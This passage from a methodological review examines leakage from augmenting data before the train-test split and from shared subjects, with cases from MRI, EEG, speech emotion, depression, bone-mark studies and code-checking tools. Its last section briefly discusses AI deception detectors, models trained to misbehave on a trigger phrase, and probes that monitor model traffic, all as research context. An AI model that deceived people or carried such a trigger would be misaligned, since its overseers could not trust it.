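The older collection has 3,064 slices from 233 patients. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) found very similar slices from the same patient in it, but no exact duplicates. Patient overlap arises when others redistribute the slices and split them into training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) checked two redistributed versions and found that 95.5% and 100% of the traceable test images shared a patient with the training set.

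Splitting data by patient identifier can still put one person's scans in both the training and test sets when researchers pool datasets, because that person may have several identifiers. *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) examined 95,129 pooled brain scans and found 1,316 groups of exact duplicates. Reviewers also confirmed 1,275 groups of near-duplicates that each seemed to come from one person, and 82% of these groups spanned more than one source dataset.

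### EEG testing with whole people held out

Razmara, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Best Practices in EEG Analysis*, recommend leave-one-subject-out cross-validation when a model has to work for new people. Each fold contains one person's data, so nobody appears in both the training and test sets. They recommend testing within a person only for personalised models. This distinction also matters in EEG-based emotion recognition.

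Wang and colleagues followed this procedure in their dementia benchmark and altered only the training windows. They averaged the predictions over each person's windows, so accuracy is the share of people classified correctly. When the task was to tell 36 Alzheimer's patients from 29 healthy people, augmentation raised accuracy from 86.2% to 87.7%, or from 56 to 57 correct out of 65, a gain well within chance. Rescaling alone or noise alone did not change the number of correct diagnoses.

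These results are much better than the 53% that Brookshire and colleagues measured for new people, so we can't conclude from the 53% that EEG is useless for detecting Alzheimer's disease. The two studies used different comparison groups, and Wang and colleagues used hand-designed features rather than a network trained on raw signals. Their 87.7% may be slightly too high because they compared more than 20 versions of the method on the same 65 people and reported the best.

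## Affective computing: emotion, stress and mental state

Affective computing is the automatic recognition of emotions and mental states from speech, faces, writing or bodily signals. In many of its studies, the same people appear in both the training and test sets, and so do altered copies of the same recordings. The two errors occur together in most of the evidence. One recent experiment on depression screening largely separates them, and in it the synthetic examples alone were associated with a rise of about 30 points.

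### Few actors and many copies

Research on emotion in speech relies heavily on a few small collections of acted recordings:

| Collection | Speakers | Clips | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 24 | 1,440 | 8 |
| EMO-DB | 10 | 535 | 7 |
| SAVEE | 4 | 480 | 7 |

Researchers often enlarge these collections by shifting the pitch of each clip, stretching it in time or adding noise. If they do this before randomly splitting the data, versions of the same clip end up in both the training and test sets, as with the augmented Alzheimer's images.

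*Bangla Speech Emotion Recognition Using Deep Learning-Based Ensemble Learning and Feature Fusion* splits the data first and states that augmentation belongs in the training set, but then adds noisy copies of test clips to enlarge the test set. This doesn't put any variants of test clips into the training set. But the noisy copies add little independent information, so the larger test set makes the score look more precise than it is.

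Studies of bodily signals are also small. *Strategies for Reliable Stress Recognition* (Bahameish, Stockman and Requena Carrión, 2024) cites a review of 46 studies on recognising emotion and stress, 43 of which had fewer than 40 participants. Researchers in this field mostly get more examples by cutting each recording into windows. One study of panic attacks used overlapping windows to get up to 1,700 examples from ten people.

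### An audit of speech emotion recognition

Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, re-ran seven models from five published papers on all three speech collections, giving 21 model-dataset pairs. They tested each pair in two ways. In the leaky version, they split the clips at random, so the same actors were in the training and test sets, and used each paper's own augmentation. In the strict version, they held out every clip from the test actors, four actors at a time on RAVDESS and one at a time on the other two collections.

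All 21 pairs scored lower in the strict version, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The small number of actors can't fully explain these drops, because the EmoFormer model also fell from 80% to 50% on a dataset with 107 speakers.

One of the five papers is by Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *An Ensemble 1D-CNN-LSTM-GRU Model with Data Augmentation for Speech Emotion Recognition*. According to the audit, they added noise, pitch shifts and time stretching to the whole dataset and then split it 80/20 at random. The paper's three individual models had these average accuracies:

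| Collection | Published | Leaky re-run | Strict re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO-DB | 91.9% | 92.2% | 54.4% |
| RAVDESS | 94.0% | 83.3% | 38.7% |
| SAVEE | 91.1% | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The leaky re-run matched the published figure on EMO-DB but fell 11 points short on RAVDESS. Baah-Mensah and Owusu had to guess some settings that the paper doesn't give, which they think is the likely reason. The measured loss on RAVDESS is therefore 45 points, from 83.3% in the leaky re-run to the strict score of 38.7%. The gap between the published 94.0% and the strict score is 55 points, but some of that comes from the imperfect replication.

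An accuracy of 38.7% is still well above the 12.5% expected from guessing on RAVDESS, and it is in line with other work on new speakers. *Multimodal emotion recognition using hybrid deep feature fusion under speaker-independent evaluation* cites an earlier result of 36.2% on RAVDESS and reports 48.1% for its own model. The best model in the audit reached 70.8% in the strict version. It builds on wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on 960 hours of unlabelled speech.

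The leaky models probably learned how each actor performs each emotion. RAVDESS has 60 clips per actor, or seven to eight per emotion. After a random 80/20 split, the training set contains about five other clips of the same actor performing the same emotion as a given test clip. Knowing how these actors perform emotions doesn't help a model with new speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude instead that most of the published performance comes from recognising the speaker rather than the emotion. This can't be quite right, because every actor performs every emotion, so a model that only recognised the actor would do no better than guessing.

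Part of the loss on SAVEE also comes from training on fewer speakers. The strict version reserves one of the four actors for testing and another for validation, which leaves two for training. (The audit's text says three, but its description of the splits includes the validation speaker.) The leaky version trains on all four. A model trained on only two speakers will do badly on a third even when there is no leakage to remove.

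### How much of the loss comes from augmentation

The audit can't show how much of the loss is due to augmentation, because its two versions appear to differ in augmentation as well as in speaker overlap. The methods section describes the augmentation as identical in both, but according to the discussion section, the strict version augmented only the training data and tested on clean recordings. If so, it removed the shared actors, the altered copies of test clips in the training set and the altered test clips all at once.

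Three of the seven models used no augmentation, so synthetic examples can't explain their losses. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Collection | Three models without augmentation | Four models with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| EMO-DB | 11 | 36 |
| RAVDESS | 17 | 43 |
| SAVEE | 26 | 59 |

The first column shows that scores can drop substantially even without synthetic data when the strict version removes shared actors and leaves fewer voices for training. Individual losses in this group ranged from 6.9 to 31.4 points.

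The models with and without augmentation also differ in kind, so the remaining 24 to 33 points may not all be due to augmentation. One of the three without augmentation is the pre-trained wav2vec model. Another, an image network applied to pictures of the sound, reached only 52% to 62% even in the leaky version, so its score could not fall far. Three of the four models with augmentation are variants of one design from Ahmed and colleagues.

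A fairer comparison is between EmoFormer, which used augmentation, and a recurrent network that didn't. Neither was pre-trained. On RAVDESS, they scored similarly in the strict version (55% and 52%), but in the leaky version EmoFormer reached 92% and the recurrent network 74%. Leakage from augmentation would produce this pattern, but so would EmoFormer being better at memorising how each actor sounds.

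One more condition would separate the effects of early augmentation and shared actors. It would split the clips at random, allowing the same actors in the training and test sets, and then augment only the training set. Comparing it with the leaky version would show what augmenting too early adds, and comparing it with the strict version would show the effect of holding actors out. Augmenting first and then splitting by actor would tell us less, because that split keeps each altered clip in the same set as its original.

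### Depression from voice

Recognising the speaker helps a model much more in depression studies, because each participant usually has a single label. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps when no augmentation is used. They used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed, and cut the participants' speech into 6,545 segments.

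The test set contained half of the segments from each of 38 people. One training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. The second was the same size, but 714 of its segments came from the 38 test speakers. A fine-tuned wav2vec model was 58.7% accurate when trained on the first set and 97.7% accurate when trained on the second. An accuracy of 58.7% is probably worse than always answering "not depressed", which would be right for about 70% of the participants in the whole collection.

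The model also correctly identified which of the 38 people was speaking in 91% of the test segments. Another type of model, which could rarely identify the speaker, gained at most eight points from the overlap. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* found that identity alone was enough to recover every participant's depression diagnosis from EEG.

In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies that detect depression from voice, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ. They judged that 12 had leakage or were at high risk of it. In most of these, the researchers put the same speakers in the training and test sets, often after cutting each recording into segments. This is repeated-measurement leakage, so the count of 12 doesn't measure how often researchers augment too early.

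The evidence behind the count also varies. For eight of the 12 studies, Sha and colleagues give a direct reason, such as published code that puts the same speakers in more than one set. Their reasons for the other four are weaker. In two, the training and validation curves matched "suspiciously", and in another the only reason given is that the whole paper is about identifying speakers.

*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) cites a review of 66 studies on detecting depression from interviews. The review found that at least six studies had the same participants in both the training and test sets, and that another 16 gave too little detail to tell.

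The suspect studies didn't report higher accuracies overall. In the accuracies that Sha and colleagues list, the median is 82% for the 12 suspect studies and 83% for the other 13. But five of the six studies with an accuracy of 90% or more are suspect. Some of the other 13 may also have leakage, since "no evidence" of leakage can just mean that a paper gives few details about its data split.

Sha and colleagues also ran a small leakage experiment with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They cut each recording in two, trained on the first halves and tested on the second halves. When the same speakers could appear in both the training and test sets, sensitivity rose from 42% to 60%, but accuracy rose only from 65% to 67%. They deliberately made this a mild test of leakage, in which everyone read the same text and each test half had only one other piece from the same speaker. The classifier also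 took a vote among five neighbours, so that piece could supply only one of the five votes.

When no speaker appeared in both the training and test data, the team found no reliable sign of depression, anxiety or loneliness in a newer dataset of recordings from 833 people. The random forest was 78% accurate for depression, but it detected only 14% of the depressed participants and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. The recordings were of set speech tasks, so the result doesn't rule out a signal in free conversation.

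### Synthetic examples as the only overlap

In *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026) changed almost nothing except the order of splitting and augmentation. They used 180 DAIC-WOZ participants and averaged each interview into one set of text, face and voice features. With one example per person, nobody's real data could be on both sides of the split, which ruled out repeated-measurement leakage.

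They made synthetic participants with a version of MixUp, which blends two real examples. For participants i and j from different classes,

$$x_{\text{new}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j,$$

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1, usually close to one end. The new example gets the label of whichever parent has the greater weight.

For each of five random 80/20 splits, they trained four model configurations in two ways. In the clean version, both parents of every synthetic example came from the training data. In the leaky version, they drew the parents from all 180 participants and kept an example if its first parent was in the training set, so the second could be a test participant. Both versions used the same test participants, so a change in class balance can't explain any difference.

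Macro-F1 was 27 to 33 points higher in the leaky version across configurations. The configuration that combined separate predictions from text and face scored 0.822 with leakage and 0.521, close to chance, without it.

Hamza-Cherif and Settouti point out that the comparison isn't perfectly matched. The clean version always had 250 synthetic examples, whereas the leaky version started with 250 and discarded those whose first parent was a test participant. In the leaky version, they also added the synthetic examples before choosing the validation data, which they used to decide when to stop training and where to set the cut-off.

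The rise is larger than the described procedure should produce. About 200 of the 250 candidates survive. In roughly 20 of these, the parent with the greater weight is a test participant, and only these examples combine a test participant's features with that person's correct label. A quarter of them go to the validation data, which leaves about 15 for 36 test participants. Even if the models always classified 15 of the test participants correctly and did as well as before on the other 21, accuracy would be only around 75%, whereas a macro-F1 of 0.82 requires about 85%. The direction of the effect is convincing, but something that the paper doesn't describe may have added to its size.

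### Posts about mental health

With long texts, researchers can leak data by both chunking and oversampling before the train-test split. In *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, Hammad and Rababah (2026) classified posts of at least 500 words by which of six Reddit mental health forums they came from. A common procedure is to cut such posts into chunks, copy chunks from the rarer classes until all classes are equally large, and then split the chunks at random. Chunks of the same post, and identical copies of the same chunk, can then end up in both the training and test sets.

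Hammad and Rababah compared this with splitting by post first and copying only training chunks. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Model | Chunk and copy first | Split first | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 | 0.028 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 | 0.201 |
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 | 0.290 |

The paper's text reports nearly perfect scores for all models in the wrong order, but in this table only XGBoost is nearly perfect. In the right order, the three models score within 0.04 of each other, so leakage caused almost all of XGBoost's large lead.

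XGBoost probably gained most because it builds its trees one after another, each correcting the remaining errors, so it can learn combinations of words that occur in only one post. Logistic regression gives each word or two-word phrase one weight across all posts, and the usual penalty on large weights makes it hard to fit one post exactly. This agrees with the ranking Roth found when duplicating test rows. But the linear support vector machine also uses one weight per phrase, and it gained 0.20. With up to 100,000 words and phrases as features, even a linear model can memorise posts if its settings allow it.

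Copying must have been extreme for the rarest class, schizophrenia. In a five-forum version of the data, posts about borderline personality disorder outnumber those about schizophrenia 43 to one, so balancing the classes would repeat each schizophrenia chunk dozens of times. This repetition matters a lot for macro-F1, which gives the smallest class as much weight as the largest.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the inflation came from copying and how much from dividing posts into chunks, because Hammad and Rababah didn't test either mistake alone. Their clean scores may also be slightly high because they split the data by post rather than by author, so someone who wrote several long posts could still be in both sets.

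Images of faces are also sometimes copied before the data is split. In *Data leakage after using RandomOverSampler*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user litvan asked about this with regard to a public image classifier, whose developer had copied images from the rarer classes before setting aside 40% of the data for testing. The developer agreed that this often causes leakage but argued that random rotations and changes in sharpness during training reduced it.

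The rotations may make exact memorisation harder, but the model still trains on the same picture with the same label. The developer did not report a score from a clean split, which would have shown whether the rotations helped.

### Stress from heart signals

Sharing participants between training and test data seems to matter less in stress detection, at least in the one comparison by Bahameish and colleagues. They used the variation in time between heartbeats to distinguish stress from relaxation, and cut the recordings into non-overlapping one-minute windows. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, which can put one person's windows in several folds, gave an average accuracy five points higher than nested cross-validation that held out whole participants. The gap was 9.2 points for a support vector machine and 2.8 for a random forest.

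Even these gaps aren't due to shared participants alone, because the nested version also separated tuning from scoring. The effect is probably small because, as in the seizure data, most participants supplied windows of both kinds. Bahameish and colleagues also scaled each recording by that person's resting heartbeat, which removes part of what makes people recognisable. They used at most a few windows per condition, far fewer than a study with heavily overlapping windows would have.

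These experiments involved no synthetic data. *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* did use SMOTE on heart signals, and correctly applied it only to the training set. The AUC barely changed, from 0.742 without SMOTE to 0.741 with it. The classes were already nearly balanced, so SMOTE had little to correct.

### How EEG emotion studies split their data

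EEG studies of emotion usually record people while they watch video clips. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 216 papers that used at least one of six popular datasets, which have 15 to 40 participants each. In 45.2% of the experiments, the researchers tested on people who were not in the training data. In 35.7% they trained and tested on the same people, and the other 19.1% were described too vaguely to tell.

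Even a personalised system should be tested on clips that are absent from that person's training data. A clip typically lasts one to four minutes, and all the EEG windows cut from the recording of a person watching it inherit the clip's label. If a team divides the windows at random, the model can get a test window right by recognising the recording it came from. The review doesn't count how many experiments divided windows this way.

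Accuracy can be modest when whole clips are held out, even if the model was trained on other clips from the same people. Kukhilava and colleagues rebuilt a published network and tested it this way on DEAP, a dataset of 32 people watching music videos. The network distinguished high from low arousal with 60.7% accuracy, below the 62.7% achieved by always predicting the more common class. It distinguished pleasant from unpleasant feelings with 59.3% accuracy, above the 50.3% achieved by the same baseline.

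## How often the error occurs and how it is found or prevented

Nobody has measured how common pre-split augmentation is across science. The best-known survey counts all types of leakage together, and narrower ones cover single fields. Outsiders can sometimes detect the error from a paper's scores alone, and researchers can check their own work by rerunning the analysis on shuffled labels. The main way to prevent the error is to split the data before augmenting it, but this doesn't help if the downloaded data already contains augmented copies.

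### 648 studies with leakage of all kinds

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 22 papers from 17 fields in which researchers report leakage in their own fields. Together, these papers identify 294 affected studies. Kapoor and Narayanan also keep a running list online, which in May 2024 had 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies.

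They distinguish eight types of leakage, in three groups:

- The training and test data are not properly separated. There may be no test set at all, researchers may pre-process all the data together or select features on all of it, or the same cases may appear in both sets.
- The model uses a feature it shouldn't have, such as blood pressure medication to predict high blood pressure.
- The test set doesn't match the claim. It may contain data from before the training period, depend on the training data (for example, because it contains the same people), or come from an unrepresentative sample.

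Oversampling before the split is one of their examples of pre-processing all the data together.

The totals cover all eight types of leakage, and the list doesn't show how many of the 648 studies augmented too early. Ten of the 41 entries, with 154 affected studies, mention joint pre-processing, but this label also covers other steps, such as filling in missing values. The review of preterm birth studies, with its 11 suspected cases of early oversampling, isn't among the ten because the list puts it under other types. Nearly a quarter of the total, 156 studies, comes from a single review of legal research that doesn't mention joint pre-processing.

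Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound. Fields use different names for the same errors, which makes a systematic search difficult, and most reviewers read the papers, not the code. When Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on civil war prediction whose code and data were available, they found errors in four, and they say that nobody could have caught these by reading the papers.

A lower bound on the number of affected studies doesn't give the share of studies affected. For 21 of the 41 entries, the list also omits the number of studies the reviewers examined.

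### Radiomics papers from 2023

Demircioğlu looked for this specific error in radiomics papers from 2023, using keywords such as "SMOTE" and "imbalance", and found 34 papers. In five (15%), resampling very probably came before splitting, and a sixth was too vague to judge. Demircioğlu concludes that the error is not widespread.

With only 34 papers in the sample, the true share of such papers with the error could plausibly be from about 6% to 30%. The share among all radiomics papers is probably lower, because the search selected papers that mention resampling or imbalance. In the preterm birth literature, 11 of 24 studies were suspect, but that field was already known for near-perfect scores. We can't infer much about other fields from either figure.

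### Bones and bootstrapping

Calder, Coil and colleagues (2022), in *Use and Misuse of Machine Learning in Anthropology*, reviewed more than 80 papers, mostly on human evolution. A typical task is to tell whether a stone tool or an animal's teeth made a mark on a bone. Several teams had added copies of existing cases to their data by bootstrapping (drawing cases at random with replacement) before splitting them into training and test sets. One of these studies reported accuracies of 99.73% to 100%.

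Another team turned 633 bone marks into a dataset of 10,000, so each mark appeared about 16 times. They then used 70% of the dataset for training and the rest for testing. Calder and colleagues calculate that fewer than six of the 633 marks would have had all their copies on one side of the split. Calder and colleagues also found several other studies that seemed to have augmented images before the split. They describe such contamination as one of the most common mistakes but don't say how many papers it affects.

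*Using machine learning on new feature sets extracted from 3D models* (Yezzi-Woodley, Terwilliger and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this leakage can inflate accuracy. The team made up 200 bone fragments with random features and random labels. Six types of model were about 50% accurate when the team split the fragments correctly, and 97% to 100% accurate when it bootstrapped them 100 times before the split.

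The effect was smaller on real data. The same team re-analysed a published dataset of 1,488 breaks on bone fragments, where the task was to tell whether humans, hyenas or wolves had broken the bone. Bootstrapping before splitting the data raised the accuracy of a random forest from 88% to 96% and that of nearest neighbours from 82% to 94%, but a linear support vector machine gained only one percentage point. The scores without bootstrapping were already inflated, because breaks from the same fragment were in both the training and test sets and shared several measurements.

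When Yezzi-Woodley and colleagues removed these shared measurements, along with redundant and wrongly recorded ones, accuracy fell to between 54% and 58%. Part of this drop may be due to the loss of useful information, so the size of the drop doesn't measure the leakage.

Two of the criticised researchers, Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano, dispute that bootstrapping inflated their results. In *On bootstrapping, data overfitting and crocodiles*, they report accuracies of 88% to 98% with proper bootstrapping and 86% to 98% with improper bootstrapping. They suggest that the effect depends on the type of data, and differs when there are few variables with few possible values.

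This is plausible because, if many bone marks have exactly the same recorded description, a test mark already has identical real marks in the training set, and copies add little. The high scores could then be largely genuine, or inflated by an error that both versions of the analysis share. But the result doesn't justify bootstrapping before the split, since a team can only find out whether it was harmless by also running the analysis correctly.

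### Checking whether the reported scores are possible

If a team augments before splitting, the test set usually contains synthetic examples. The reported scores may then be impossible for the original data. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turned this into a test that needs neither code nor data. For a single test set, it works as follows:

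1. Take the number of positive and negative cases in the test set, as the paper describes it.
2. List every possible result, from no correct labels in either class to all correct in both.
3. Calculate the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for each possible result.
4. Compare these with the reported scores, allowing for rounding.

If no possible result matches all the reported scores, either the scores or the description of the evaluation must be wrong. This check involves no statistical inference, so it can't raise a false alarm by chance.

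Cross-validation is harder to check because papers often report averages over folds, and these averages depend on how many positives each fold contains. If the paper doesn't report these counts, the program tries every way of distributing the cases over the folds. For each one, it uses integer programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of conditions, to check whether any set of results could give the reported averages.

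Fazekas and Kovács applied this to one of the 11 suspect preterm birth papers. The paper reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33% from five-fold cross-validation. The original data has 38 positives and 262 negatives, and none of the 918 ways to distribute these over five folds could have produced the three scores. The paper mentioned increasing the positives to 244 by oversampling, but didn't make clear whether the synthetic ones were also used for testing. With 244 positives, the program found a way to produce the scores.

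In this case, simple arithmetic is enough. Five equal folds of the original data have 60 recordings each, so the average accuracy must be a whole number of correct labels divided by 300. With 283 correct labels it is 94.33%, and with 284 it is 94.67%, so 94.47% is impossible. With 244 positives, all three scores fit if the model labelled 223 positives and 255 negatives correctly:

$$\frac{223}{244}=91.39\%,\qquad \frac{255}{262}=97.33\%,\qquad \frac{223+255}{244+262}=94.47\%.$$

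This is more convincing than the program's solution, in which one fold had 1 positive and 101 negatives and another had 100 positives and 1 negative.

The three scores also reveal the class balance of the test set. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of positives and negatives. The share of positives, π, is therefore

$$\pi=\frac{\text{specificity}-\text{accuracy}}{\text{specificity}-\text{sensitivity}}=\frac{0.9733-0.9447}{0.9733-0.9139}\approx 0.48.$$

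The share of positives is 0.13 in the original data and 0.48 with 244 positives. A reader can calculate this share for any paper that reports accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, unless sensitivity and specificity are so close that rounding errors dominate. If the scores are averages over folds, the calculation is exact only when the folds have the same size and class balance.

The consistency test can only detect a changed test set. If a team augments the data before splitting it and then removes the synthetic examples from the test set, its scores will be possible for the original data, even though the training set still contains examples made from test cases. The scores may look impossible if a team instead splits first and oversamples both sets separately, although no training example was made from a test case.

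The test also doesn't cover AUC, and it is weaker when the test set is large or the paper rounds its scores heavily. Impossible scores can have other causes. Fazekas and Kovács tested seven highly cited papers on skin lesions and found two whose scores did not match the evaluation they described. One of the two had used an unusual way of weighting the classes. In three others, only a few scores were inconsistent, possibly because of typing errors.

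### Rerunning the analysis on shuffled labels

Researchers with access to the data and code can run a more general test, in which they shuffle the labels and rerun the entire analysis. In a study with augmentation, the steps are:

1. Shuffle the labels among the real cases. The class sizes stay the same, but the features no longer say anything about the labels.
2. Rerun every step in its original order, including augmentation, feature selection, splitting and the choice of settings.
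3. Record the AUC and repeat with new shuffles.
4. Compare the average AUC with 0.5.

Augmenting the data before the split still causes leakage after the labels are shuffled, because each synthetic example gets the new label of its parents. If a case now labelled "ill" is in the test set, its synthetic children in the training set are also labelled "ill", so the model can classify it correctly from its closeness to them, just as with real labels. If the team augments only the training data, a test case has no such children and the average AUC should be close to 0.5.

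One shuffle isn't enough for a small dataset. On the preterm birth data, chance alone moves the AUC by about 0.05, so a single result of 0.58 could easily be due to chance. The average of 20 shuffles is accurate to about 0.01, precise enough to detect leakage as large as that in the earlier experiments with random labels.

To detect augmentation done before the train-test split, the labels have to be shuffled before the augmentation. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, recommends shuffling only the training labels when scores look too high. This would miss the leak, because synthetic samples made from a test case would get random labels unrelated to that case's label, and the score would fall to chance level whether or not there was a leak.

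*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents an R package that includes shuffled-label tests. The meaning of such a test depends on whether the model is retrained after the labels are shuffled. A test that keeps the model's original predictions and shuffles only the labels they are compared with shows whether the predictions are related to the real labels. This relationship exists for any model that works, with or without leakage.

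If each person contributed several recordings, researchers can shuffle labels by person or by recording. Yagis and colleagues gave all of a person's brain slices the same random label, so the networks could score well by recognising people. If each slice had its own random label, recognising the person would not help, but copies made afterwards would still share their parent slice's label. Shuffling by slice could therefore isolate the leakage from augmentation, but the brain-imaging experiments have not included this test.

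A random-label test doesn't detect the leak if the copies were already in the downloaded data, because each copy would get its own random label. Researchers would have to give all versions of an image the same random label, so they need to know which versions belong together.

A high score on shuffled labels doesn't show which step caused it, because choosing the best of many models on the same folds used to score them will also push the AUC above 0.5. Researchers can find the cause by correcting one step at a time. Subtracting the excess over 0.5 from the score on real labels doesn't reliably remove the effect of leakage, because leakage can't raise an already high score as much.

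### Tools that read analysis code

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that checks for leakage in Python notebooks, documents that combine code with its output. The program follows each dataset from loading to training and testing without running the code. It records which operations handle each row separately, which combine information from several rows, and which create new rows from existing ones, as SMOTE does. If the code creates new rows and then splits the data, the program treats the training and test sets as related and reports a leak.

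To test the program, one of the researchers labelled 100 notebooks by hand, and a second helped to settle cases where the labels and the program disagreed. They corrected the hand labels for seven notebooks, so people also find these errors difficult to spot. The program could analyse 94 of the notebooks. It checked each for three types of leakage and got 92.9% of the 282 decisions right.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never reported leakage would have been right 79% of the time. Of the 41 leaks the tested program reported, 40 were real, but it missed 19 of 59, most often because the notebook used a library it didn't support. It also failed to track models that the code had saved to a file and loaded again. Only eight of the 100 notebooks had what Yang and colleagues call overlap leakage, the type that includes oversampling before the split, so the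 test is weak evidence of how reliably the program finds this error.

The team then ran it on 107,603 public notebooks from GitHub, a website for sharing code. It reported overlap leakage in 6.5% of them and at least one of the three types in 29.6%. We can't infer from the 6.5% how often published studies augment too early, because overlap leakage also includes training directly on test data, and many of the notebooks are homework or hobby projects.

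Newer tools make such checks easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (2025) builds on an existing program that checks code for leakage. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds support for notebooks in the VS Code editor, lists the leaks it finds, and can change the code to remove them.

Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, trained models to recognise leakage from labelled examples instead of writing rules for it. They collected 1,904 pieces of code. Their best method reached an F2 score of 0.72. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every leak than to avoiding false alarms. By selecting which examples people should label next, the method needed only 698 labelled examples instead of 1,523. The score isn't comparable with the results of Yang and colleagues, who used different code and measures.

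Code alone doesn't show what happened to a file before the program loaded it. If someone has already added rotated copies to an image collection, the code that splits it can look correct. If a study doesn't share its code, outsiders can't use these tools.

### Splitting first and recording parents

Software can make splitting the data before augmenting it the default. In R, the tidymodels packages let researchers put SMOTE and the model into one workflow, which runs SMOTE separately on the training part of each fold and skips it for the test part. In one documentation example, SMOTE increases the rarer class in the training data from 20 to 180 cases and leaves the test set unchanged at 5 rare and 45 common cases. The Python package imbalanced-learn has an equivalent.

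This protection only covers steps inside the workflow. The documentation warns against running SMOTE on the whole dataset before cross-validation. The same problem arises if a team trains a GAN separately on all the data and loads its output as if it were real. The workflow can also put recordings from the same person in both the training and test sets unless researchers specify a grouped split.

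Grouping each synthetic example in the same fold as its parent works for flipped images or noisy recordings, but is of little use for SMOTE or generators, which combine several cases. Grouping also doesn't fix other errors. In an artificial example by Korkmaz with 40 people and three measurements each, grouping the folds by person gave an AUC of 0.54. Adding a feature calculated from each person's labels raised the AUC to 0.92 with the same folds.

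Researchers can also record each synthetic example's parents, meaning the real examples it was generated from. After the split, they can count how many synthetic training examples have a parent in the test set. The count should be zero. In Roy's churn experiment, 36.6% of the synthetic training points had a parent in the test set. The record has to include all parents, because a SMOTE point can have one parent in the training set and the other in the test set. For a GAN or similar generator, the record should list all the cases it was trained on.

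The simplest precaution is to set aside real test cases before doing anything else and leave them unchanged. This keeps synthetic examples out of the test set and prevents researchers from generating training examples from test cases. It doesn't help if people in the test set also appear in the training data, or if the team uses the test set repeatedly to choose between models.

None of these methods works for a downloaded collection that already contains augmented copies with no record of their parents, like the Alzheimer's images on Kaggle. Researchers can instead look for the unaltered originals or search for near-duplicates. *bioLeak* includes a near-duplicate search for tabular data, but the results of any such search depend on how similar two examples must be to count as a match. A strict threshold will find plain copies but can miss a SMOTE point halfway between its parents, while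 a loose one will also flag real cases that are alike by chance.

### External data and checklists

Testing on data from another hospital can expose the error even if the original team did not notice it. None of the synthetic samples in the training set were generated from the new patients, so a score that came from leakage should fall. But it may also fall because the patients or scanners are different. Demircioğlu expects that researchers who see such a drop would probably blame overfitting or unstable image features rather than the resampling. External data can also overlap with the training data if both draw on the same public collection.

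Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, explaining why the test data had no influence on training, why each feature is legitimate, and why the test set fits the scientific claim. They say the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four faulty civil war papers, but this is a weak test because they already knew what the errors were. They later developed REFORMS with other researchers, a broader 32-item checklist that covers the whole study, including leakage.

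A checklist can help researchers notice a mistake while they can still correct it, but a team that doesn't understand the problem may unknowingly give a wrong answer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. These are often missing. Of the six radiomics papers that Demircioğlu judged suspect or unclear, only one shared its data, and that dataset lacked the outcomes needed to train a model.

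Even without code, a paper can give enough detail for readers to check the most important points. In their guide to testing models, *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) say it is not enough to write that a study used ten-fold cross-validation. They want papers to state what counts as an independent case and which data each processing step used. For augmentation, it would also help to report how many real and synthetic examples of each class were in the training and test sets. Readers could then see whether the test set contained only real examples and check whether the scores are possible given those counts.

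## How the same error could enter model-generated safety evaluations

AI safety researchers often use language models to write the examples they train and test detectors of bad behaviour on. Many of these examples can be variants of a few seed examples, which are hand-written or real items that the model is told to vary or imitate. If researchers split such a set at random and train a classifier on one part, they repeat the error of augmenting before the split. A model that is only tested on the set does not learn from a training part in this way, but its score can still be much less precise than one would expect from the number of test items.

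### Why researchers generate the data

Safety researchers want to detect deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and high-stakes requests, where a bad answer could do serious harm. Real examples with reliable labels are scarce. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks clear examples of strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. To label an example, a researcher has to know what the model believed and intended. A model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears may only be reacting automatically to the phrase, and a model that plays a liar in a fictional scenario may be following instructions.

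The shortage is a particular problem for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Probes cost almost nothing to run, so a company could use them to monitor all its traffic. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that their training data are almost always synthetic, because labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor. Tests of whole models use generated text too. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* estimates that 45% of the safety benchmarks in one database contain model-written questions.

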